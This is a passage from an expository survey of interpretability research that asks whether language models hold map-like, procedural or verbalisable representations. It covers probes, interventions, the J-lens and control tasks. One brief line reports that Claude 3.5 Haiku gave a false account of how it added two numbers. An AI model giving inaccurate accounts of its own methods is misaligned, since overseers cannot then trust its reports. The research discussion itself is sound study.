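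But a function vector is more than an arbitrary name. Todd and colleagues combined vectors for tasks on lists of countries:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item.

The combined vector should make the model find the last country in a list and give its capital. GPT-J did this with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% after ten examples and 15% with a vector extracted directly from the full task. If the vectors were just arbitrary labels for tasks, adding and subtracting them would not produce this result. They seem to have one part for choosing a word and another for what to do with it. The method doesn't always work. When the task was to translate the last word of a list into French, the combined vector reached 6% accuracy, compared with 45% with examples.

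Hendel and colleagues write the task vector as θ and the ability to answer as *f*(*x*; θ), which needs both the vector and the model's weights, so a task vector is not a skill by itself. If damage to a model's later layers left it unable to translate, the earlier layers could still produce the translation vector, and a probe could still detect it. Hendel and colleagues say that they do not explain how the model uses the vector to calculate its answers, which is what a transformation rule would explain.

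### Directive representation or trigger?

The antonym vector leads to "light" in one run and "cold" in another. Under Ward's criterion, a directive representation must lead to one outcome through different behaviours. The vector would meet this criterion if each answer counted as a different behaviour. But the model might be running a single look-up procedure on different words, in which case the vector would be a trigger for that procedure.

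Longer outputs seem to offer better evidence. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes wrote the rest of a sentence in French, although the examples had contained only single words. Writing French could be an outcome the model reaches in many ways. However, Todd and colleagues added the vector at every new token, so it might have triggered a new translation each time. Adding it only at the start would show whether the model continues towards the same outcome.

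The two-way tasks suggest that the vector acts as a trigger. A vector that represented "switch the case" should produce a capital letter after "b" and a lowercase letter after "B". Dong and colleagues' vector did not do this reliably. The antonym vector did better, working whichever word of a pair came first.

The most direct test would use Ward's point that the other behaviours need only be possible, as when an obstacle blocks the arm's usual path to a grasp. Researchers could block a language model's usual path by finding and switching off the neurons through which the antonym vector normally works. Before adding the vector, they would have to check that the damaged model could still find opposites in some other way, for instance when a prompt gives a dictionary-style definition. If adding the vector then led the model to use that other route, the vector would represent the outcome. If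 the vector had no effect, it would be a trigger for the procedure that the researchers had removed.

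## Map-like and image-like structure in language models

People who try to recall how many windows their home has often report picturing the rooms and counting. Since the 1970s, psychologists have disputed whether this means the mind works with something like a picture. A similar question arises for language models, whose activations sometimes form a map, a circle or a curve. Researchers can change those activations and observe the effect on the model, which the psychologists could not do with mental images.

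### The imagery debate

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight people 1,600 pairs of line drawings of objects made from ten cubes. Half the pairs showed the same object at different angles, and the rest showed an object and its mirror image, which no rotation could make match. For matching pairs, the time people took to say that they matched rose linearly with the angle between them, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°. People seemed to turn one object in their minds at about 60° per second until it lined up with the other.

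In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues asked people to memorise a map of an invented island, picture it, and shift their attention from one landmark to another. This took longer when the landmarks were further apart, as if people were scanning a picture. Kosslyn took results like this as evidence that mental images are *depictive*, meaning that distances between parts of the image correspond to distances on the object.

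Zenon Pylyshyn replied that propositions could explain the same results. People know that a turning object passes through all the angles in between, and on his account they imagine a rotation by simulating what they would expect to see. Their response times would then reflect what they know about objects, whatever format their mental representations take. He reported that distance no longer affected response times when people had to give the compass direction from one landmark to another, a task that also used the imagined map but did not require them to scan it.

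John Anderson, the psychologist behind the theory of production rules, argued in 1978 that behaviour alone could not settle the matter, because a theorist can assume a different format and still predict the same behaviour by assuming different processes. For example, a program could describe an object in sentences such as "the top arm is at 40°" and change the angle by one degree per step. It would take twice as long to turn the object 80° as 40°, even though it uses no picture. Another program could store a picture and redraw it at any angle in a single step, so the angle would not affect its response time. Response times are evidence of how many steps a process takes, but they don't show whether those steps operate on sentences or pictures.

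### When a system uses a correspondence

A *structural correspondence* matches states inside a system with things outside it, so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Place cells are a standard example, because cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a correspondence is not enough for representation, because correspondences are too easy to find. Neurons differ slightly in colour, so someone could match them with the objects in a room so that darker neurons went with heavier objects. The brain would still not represent weight by colour, because nothing in it responds to the colour of neurons.

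Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence, which involves two conditions. *Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the relations between the states. *Success relevance* means that the system does better at its task when those relations more closely match the relations between things outside it. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids, and the brain might use those distances, but the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

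Success relevance is hard to establish for a language model because the structure of text can resemble the structure of the world it describes. If writers mention neighbouring cities together, for example, activations that mirror geography might help a model only because they also mirror word use. Williams suggests moving the activations closer to the real-world structure in some runs and closer to the word statistics in others, then comparing the effects on performance. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

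The standard for good performance also depends on the model's training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer for a model trained only to predict text, but not for one whose later training rewarded true answers.

### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained linear probes to predict dates, such as the years in which historical figures died. In the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world and 84% of the variation in years of death. They accounted for only 36% of the variation in the positions of places within New York City, many of them obscure.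 Nonlinear probes did little better on any of these tasks.

The predicted positions form a recognisable map of the world when plotted, but the geography could come from the probe rather than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have only a yes-or-no feature for each country, such as "is in France". A linear probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. This would put every French town at the centre of France, but the plot would still look like a map.

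To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the country was in the training data and 0.164 when it was not. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because the result could also come from yes-or-no features for regions larger than countries.

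There is some evidence that models use these features. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and found that holding the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted. Williams describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed activations in two older models away from the correct latitude and longitude, which made the models worse at naming the country a city is in.

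These interventions show that changing the represented date or position can change a model's output. They do not show that the model uses the map as a map, by comparing two cities' positions to work out how far apart they are. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the same activations matched word statistics better than geography.

### What yes-or-no probes miss

The countries example shows how a probe can build a map out of yes-or-no features, but yes-or-no probes can also miss a map that a network has. Suppose a sketch map shows only how three towns, Ash, Birch and Cole, are ordered from south to north and from west to east. Six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Cole north of Ash?", cover everything on it. Two networks read descriptions of many such maps. The *map network* stores two numbers for each town, one for how far north it is and one for how far east. The *list network* stores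 the six answers as ones and zeros.

A linear probe for any of the six questions can be right every time on both networks. For "Is Cole north of Ash?", the probe on the map network subtracts Ash's northward number from Cole's and checks whether the result is positive. On the list network, it reads a single entry. A researcher could therefore recover every fact on the map with six perfect probes and still not know which network contains a map.

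An intervention would reveal the difference, as with the two networks that represented towns along a road. Suppose Cole is north of Birch, and Birch is north of Ash. Moving Ash in the map network always leaves a possible map. In the list network, changing only the answer to "Is Cole north of Ash?" puts Ash north of Cole but leaves Cole north of Birch and Birch north of Ash. No map can satisfy all three.

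Researchers may also be able to tell the two networks apart by the probes' weights, though not by their answers. In the map network, the weights for "Is Cole north of Ash?" are the sum of the weights for "Is Cole north of Birch?" and "Is Birch north of Ash?", because Birch's number cancels out. In the list network, each probe reads a separate entry, so its weights have no such relation to the others. Comparing the weights of several yes-or-no probes might therefore reveal a map that no single probe reveals, but researchers would still need to intervene on the network to learn whether it uses the map.

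### Family trees made of links

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models store relations as positions or as separate links. They studied 11 models with 600 million to 70 billion weights, on tasks such as family trees and age comparisons. A typical prompt was "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", followed by a question about an unstated relation, such as how Carol is related to Alice. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

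A model could do this by giving each person a position as it reads, as a family tree puts each generation on its own row. Or it could store the two stated links and combine them when it reaches the question. To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt that began "Alice has mother Beth" and then continued like the original. They ran the original prompt again, replacing its activations for "has daughter Carol" with those from the second prompt.

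In the second prompt, Carol and Alice are both Beth's daughters. If Carol's activations contained her position in the whole tree, they would place her in Alice's generation, and the model should call her Alice's sister. If they contained only her link to Beth, Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter. The models' answers mostly matched what separate links would predict. In some cases, mainly with family trees, they moved towards the answer that positions would predict, so the models may also keep some information about position.

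Another experiment separated people's names from their places in the tree. Qin and colleagues replaced the activation for the first "Beth" with the one for "Eve" from a prompt about a different family of the same shape. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. With a more precise edit, they made a model answer that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy, from the other family. No family tree allows both answers. The contradiction resembles the one in the list network but has a different cause. The model uses one route to find a person's place from their name and another to find a name from its place.

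Qin and colleagues call this structure a cognitive map in the broad sense of an internal representation that supports conclusions beyond the information the system was given. It is more like a diagram of stations and the lines between them than a map with distances. It is also better organised than the list network, because the models derive longer relations from the links, so changing one link changes every relation that depends on it. The interventions show that the models use this structure and that it is mostly not a system of coordinates.

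### Days arranged in a circle

In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that models use these circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". But GPT-2, an older model, also has the circles and performs very poorly on the task. Feucht and colleagues' study of months, described in the section on addition, also found that a Llama model adds ordinary numbers instead of moving around the circle. The model does use the activation to identify the month in the question, but it could do that with twelve unrelated labels.

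If the circle of days represented time continuously, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday should represent a time in between, such as late Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases for early and late times shift a day's activation slightly towards its neighbours. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model uses these shifts. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation around it at a steady speed. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

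Naming a time of day moved the activation round the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

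They also tried prompts that were ambiguous between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation moved towards the centre of the ring along the line for one of the days and did not settle between the two. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Other research suggests that such an arrangement can come from the statistics of text, perhaps because neighbouring days appear in similar contexts.

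Days may be an unusually favourable case for this conclusion, because there are only seven and nothing between them has a name. The steps also shrank, but did not disappear, when Gupta and colleagues left out the model's predictions for the names of days. Colours vary continuously, so they would be a better test of whether models can use the space between familiar points.

### Counting characters along a curve

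The best evidence that a language model computes with geometry comes from a study of how one predicts line breaks. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts their text has to predict where each line breaks. It receives tokens, which vary in length, without being given their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

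The model's average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters so far on the line form a twisting curve that takes six dimensions to describe well, so the model does not store the count as a single number that grows along a straight line. A linear probe still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, because a straight line through the curve puts the counts in roughly the right order.

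The curve matters for detecting that a line is nearly full. Some attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. If each quantity were a single number, attention would only multiply the two. A count of 45 would give 2,250 on a 50-character line and 3,600 on an 80-character line, which has far more room left, so no single cut-off could work for both.

Angles avoid this problem. In a simplified version, let each character be worth 2°, so that a count of 45 is at 90° and a width of 50 is at 100°. The head turns the count forward by 10° and takes the cosine of the angle that remains, which is highest when the two line up:

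score = cos(2° × count + 10° − 2° × width).

A count of 45 on a 50-character line and a count of 75 on an 80-character line both score 1, while a count of 45 on an 80-character line scores only 0.5. The same turn therefore detects that five characters are left, whatever the line width. The real model has several such heads, each with a different turn, and combines their outputs to estimate the remaining space more precisely. It then compares this estimate with the length of the next word.

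Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by intervening on a prompt where the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line. They replaced the part of the activation that encoded the count with the average for other counts, and the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to do this. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in some computer files. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to these characters, and the model no longer predicted a line break.

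This case meets Williams's condition of causal sensitivity, because the heads respond to the angle between two states. It also largely avoids his worry about word statistics, because the length of a line is a property of the text itself and the model can get it right without contact with the outside world.

The researchers did not find this with probes alone. They say their first attempt to understand the task by probing and patching "turned out poorly". They had trained probes for a single number and had not thought to separate the current count from the line width, which the model represents mainly at line breaks. They made progress after using a method similar to a sparse autoencoder to find features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Later they trained 150 yes-or-no probes, one for each count. Comparing the probes' weights revealed the curve, and the same comparison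 would work for the map network in the sketch-map example.

### Imagery tasks given to language models

None of these structures is a picture. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) adapted a 1989 experiment by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah to test whether language models can do tasks that seem to need one. One item is to imagine a capital D, turn it 90° to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, which could not have been in the models' training data.

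They gave the items to a range of models and to 100 people, who heard the instructions and were not allowed to draw. Other people and the two researchers then rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer described the intended shape.

| Participant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
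| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales argue that the best models solved the items by reasoning in language, which would mean that the task does not require pictures. As evidence, they cite GPT-5, which did much better when it could write more reasoning before answering. Letting o3 generate an image at each step lowered its score to 2.77. They connect this with *aphantasia*, a condition in which people report having no mental images but do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks. The one participant who had no imagery at all, according to a standard questionnaire, had the fifth-highest score of the 100.

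The comparison with people is less secure than it looks from the averages. McCarty and Morales count o3 as better than people, but the difference does not meet the stricter significance threshold they set to correct for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.0067, threshold 0.0028). Their own ratings also made up half of every score. A model that writes out its reasoning can refer back to each step, while the participants had to keep the whole figure in mind.

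Anderson's 1978 objection raises the larger difficulty. A model's written reasoning consists of words, but the activations that produce each word could have any format. They might contain something like coordinates for the parts of the figure, which the model updates when it reads "turn it 90° to the left". McCarty and Morales allow for this. They note that models trained only on text can learn spatial relations, and that some psychologists distinguish *spatial imagery* (where things are) from *object imagery* (how they look). Some of the models may also have been trained on pictures, but their developers have not published the details. The poor results with generated images are weak evidence against internal pictures, because image generators often make mistakes when combining shapes.

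Choosing between these explanations would require looking inside a model that can do the task. The four models in the study with publicly available weights all did worse than people, and the ones that did best are closed to outside researchers. With access to a capable model, researchers could look for the position of each part of the figure in its activations, then change the D's position after the model had read the instructions but before it attached the J. If the model had a spatial layout, it should attach the J to the D in its new position and still identify the figure as an umbrella. If it had a list of separate statements about where each part was, it might put the J where the D used to be.

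## Stating a rule and applying it

Psychologists separate factual from procedural knowledge partly by what people can report. People can usually state the facts they know, but many fast typists would struggle to list the letters on the bottom row of a keyboard. Similarly, some patients with amnesia learnt to read mirror writing but did not remember practising it. Researchers can look for a similar separation in language models by comparing what a model writes about a rule with how well it follows the rule.

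Truth probes will be a poor guide to models' skills if models can state rules without being able to apply them, or the reverse.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, though it seemed to recognise the mistake when they asked about the result. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

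*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands haikus. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it passes a test that would be good evidence of understanding in a person, but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

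Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required writing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They got just over a quarter of the questions wrong when deciding whether something was an example. The reported failure rate for these questions is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

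The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways. They support this with examples of the models' mistakes, not with a measured error rate for people. Applying a concept can also require abilities beyond knowing its definition. To write a Shakespearean sonnet, a model has to find rhymes and keep to a metre, and failing at either wouldn't show that it lacks the concept of a sonnet.

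Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, found a wider gap on economics questions about two firms that choose where to locate along a line and then set their prices. For three of the questions, an automated judge assessed separately whether a model identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle and applied it correctly in only one of 135 answers. Its answers to these questions still averaged 5.76 out of 10 with an ordinary prompt, so the judge's standard for correct application was presumably strict.

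### Describing a behaviour learnt from examples

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tell me about yourself* that some models could describe a behaviour after learning it only from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with openly available models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to choose risky gambles and another to write insecure code. They trained others to play a game in which the model tries to make someone say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first. The training never included a description of the behaviour.

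The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models described their behaviour accurately in 100% of answers about gambling and 85% of answers about code. In the word game, the figures were 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

These results came from a very small change to each model. Bozoukov and colleagues left the original weights *W* of one layer alone and trained an addition to them, so that an input *x* now gave the output

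*Wx* + *c*(*a*·*x*)*b*,

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers set by training and *c* is a fixed number. Since *a*·*x* is a single number, the addition can only move the output along the direction *b*. The researchers then went a step further and added one constant vector to the original model's activations. This worked about as well, with accurate descriptions in 100% of answers about gambling, 87% about code, and 66% and 61% in the word game.

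A single vector can be enough to produce these self-descriptions, so they may involve little self-knowledge. A vector that made the idea of risk more prominent could push a model towards risky gambles and make it answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The answer would be accurate, but the model would not have reached it by examining its own choices. The vectors also seem specific to their subjects. Those for gambling and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one on questions about the other produced accurate descriptions in only 10% to 22% of answers.

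*Looking Inward* (2024) provides better evidence that a model can have information about itself that other models lack. It reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

In both cases, the models reported what they tend to do, not how they do it. A model could correctly report that it writes insecure code without being able to explain how it chooses each line. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers suggests that describing a method is harder than describing a tendency.

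### Verbalisable representations

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method for finding the information inside a model that the model could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting a plan a person can describe with the brain activity that controls their breathing.

The method, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model will say later. If *h* is the activation for one token at some layer, and *h*′ is the final-layer activation for that token or a later one, the researchers calculate

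*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

over many tokens in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by *J*, and converting the result into words with the model's own final step, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to a particular word in only one text. The researchers call this tool the *J-lens*.

Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own direction in the J-lens. The *J-space* part of an activation is what a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, can reproduce. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

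The J-lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The J-lens shows the result of each step here, but not the rule that turns 21 into 42.

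The researchers also found that models use some information without putting it in the J-space, such as the character count that helps them predict line breaks. To show this, they gave a model the same text with different tasks, then changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties throughout the J-space.

| Task | Is the count visible in the J-lens? | Normal result | Result after the change |
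|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | No | Line breaks at about the right place | No change |
| Give the number of characters | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every one. The model therefore has the count in a form it can use to break lines, and converts it into a form it can put into words when the task requires it.

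A similar experiment with Spanish passages is less conclusive. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers intervened only at the tokens of the question, rather than at every token as in the line-break experiment, so the model could have taken the language from the unchanged passage.

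The J-lens detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and changing the directions for small numbers often failed to change the answers. A quantity missing from the J-lens could therefore still be in a verbalisable form that the method doesn't detect. The researchers also suggest defining "automatic" tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks can be done without it.

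Removing the strongest J-space contents is a broader test. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, write with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this left most of the model's basic abilities intact but impaired flexible reasoning. They compare the results to visual illusions, which can change what people report seeing without necessarily affecting how they move their hands.

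The claim that a line has 46 characters is true or false whether or not the model can report the count. So the distinction between what a model can and can't put into words differs from the distinction between facts and skills. A probe could detect the count in the activations the model uses to break lines, even when the J-lens shows no number.

### When probes do better than the model's answers

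If a model represents information it can't express in its answers, a probe should sometimes outperform those answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two kinds of analogy. *Rhetorical* parallels were phrases with matching structure in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". *Narrative* parallels were short stories that illustrated the same proverb. Each task was to rank candidates by how closely they paralleled a given text, and a perfect ranking scored 1.

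A probe on a small Llama model scored 0.93 on rhetorical parallels, but the model scored only 0.18 when prompted to rate the candidates. On narrative parallels, both scored about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but can't use it to follow an instruction.

Their own control makes this doubtful. Parallel phrases in a sermon tend to be close together, and ranking candidates by distance alone scored 0.98, better than the probe. The activations came from whole sermons, so the probe could have detected how close the phrases were, whereas the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue. The gap could therefore be due to information that the probe had and the prompts left out.

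The equal scores on stories are not good evidence of agreement either. The model rated the matching story higher than the non-matching one 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. Larger models did much better from prompts alone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.9 on rhetorical parallels, so the task is possible without knowing how far apart the phrases are.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for the gap in the models' activations. They gave seven models mathematical problems from ReliableMath, an existing test set whose creators made many problems unsolvable by removing information or adding a contradiction. One problem was to count the possible licence plates with two different letters, but it also required the two letters to be the same. Llama-3.1-8B still calculated an answer of 1,170.

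The researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's response would treat it as solvable. On the licence plates, the solvability probe correctly classified the problem as impossible, while the response probe predicted that the model would try to solve it. Across the seven models, the solvability probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87 and the response probes 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes' directions had a similarity of 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Telling a model that a problem might be unsolvable usually changed the response probe's prediction more often than the solvability probe's.

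Xiros and colleagues call the solvability direction "knowledge", but the researchers supplied its labels. A probe could learn to detect signs of editing, such as a missing number, even if the model had not worked out that the problem was impossible. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two probes for the same label would be.

When the researchers added both directions in a small Qwen model, it more often identified unsolvable problems as having no solution. They had to apply the change only where the solvability probe indicated an unsolvable problem, because otherwise the model also gave up on solvable ones. In the Gemma and Llama models, the same method changed the probes' scores but not the answers. A probe could decode solvability in those models, but there is no evidence that the models use the direction it found.

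Even in the Qwen model, both probes have true-or-false labels, one about the problem and the other about the response. They separate recognising something from saying it, which is different from separating knowing a fact from having a skill.

### What models learn procedures from

A model's training data offers another way to compare facts with procedures. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents had most influenced a model's answers. Removing each document and training the model again would be far too expensive, so they used an approximation,

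influence of *x* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

Here *L*(*x*) is the model's loss on document *x*, and its gradient ∇*L*(*x*) describes how training on the document would change the weights. *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. If *f* is the log-probability of the answer, ∇*f* describes how that log-probability changes with the weights. A positive result means that giving the document more emphasis in training should make the answer more likely.

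They applied this to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and 5 million documents from their training data. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, though the layout of the answers explained part of the effect.

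The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical ones for the smaller model, and to 30% and 0% for the larger one. The training data contained many of the intermediate results, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but the documents containing them were not among the most influential. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included some that gave the method, often as a formula or computer code, for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

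Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data, and they acknowledge that the models could instead have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the documents they found were so relevant to the questions.

Two later papers ran a more direct test by changing the training data instead of estimating its influence. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on sequences generated by algorithms improved particular reasoning abilities, which differed by type of sequence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that starting with this kind of abstract data improved later training on language, code and mathematics. These results suggest that models can learn some useful procedures separately from facts about the world.

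Learning from different documents doesn't mean that a model stores two kinds of knowledge. The formula for a slope, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), appears in textbooks as a fact about lines. An intellectualist could say that the models learnt a general fact from these textbooks and a particular fact from a page about Mount Everest. Under Anderson's theory, a model could also start from a stated rule and end up with a procedure that no longer uses the statement.

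### Unreliable performance or two kinds of knowledge

These gaps might mean that models are unreliable. A person who knows how to add sometimes gets a sum wrong, and nobody concludes that they know the rule but lack the skill. The definition of potemkin understanding does not distinguish an occasional error from a missing skill. It treats a model's interpretation of a concept as fixed, so a single error is enough for the model to count as misunderstanding the concept.

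Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o's classification contradicted what it had been asked to write in 32% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has conflicting notions of the same concept. But the same contradictions would appear if the model sometimes made a mistake while writing and then classified the result correctly.

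Random slips are a less convincing explanation for the failures of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its judgments of its own examples were inconsistent in only 2% of cases, yet it failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks on concepts it had defined correctly. If those failures had been random, it should have rejected its own examples more often. The tests used different prompts, so this is only weak evidence that some of its mistakes were systematic.

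If a model has a skill but uses it unreliably, a better prompt should help. Singh asked models to state the relevant principles, make predictions from them, and then decide. This closed the gap between identifying and applying principles for GPT-5-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, which suggests that it already had the skill. None of the four special prompts closed the gap for GPT-4.1-mini, which may have lacked the skill or may have had it without the prompts bringing it out. Even for GPT-5-mini, the average score over all eight questions rose by only 0.31 points out of 10.

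Unreliability cannot explain the result of the line-break experiment, because the model was nearly always right. One change to its activations altered the number it reported without altering where it broke the line, which is evidence that the model uses the same quantity in two ways. The experiment does not test whether the model keeps a statement of the line-breaking rule apart from the mechanism that applies it, because the researchers changed only the number and not the rule.

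In another experiment, the same researchers found that what a model is ready to say can affect what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations even without an interruption, although they had not trained it directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. Stating a rule and applying it are therefore not separate for every rule a model follows. A probe for the stated principle might predict ethical behaviour much better than a probe for the reported character count would predict line breaks.

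## How to test whether a probe misses a skill

A probe misses a skill if a network can do a task but the probe gives the same result as it would for a network that can't. Showing this requires evidence of the skill from a source other than the probe. The network's answers are some evidence, but different procedures can give the same answers, and a network may have most of a skill before it answers well.

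Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between carrying information and using it in *Use and usability*. They also consider whether the information is useful for the system's goals and whether other parts of the system could use it in its current format. A linear probe detects information in only one format, so it can miss information that the network uses in another.

### Control tasks

Control tasks help distinguish what a network encodes from what the probe learns in its own training. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags in their data and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random tags only by recognising each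 word and memorising its tag.

*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

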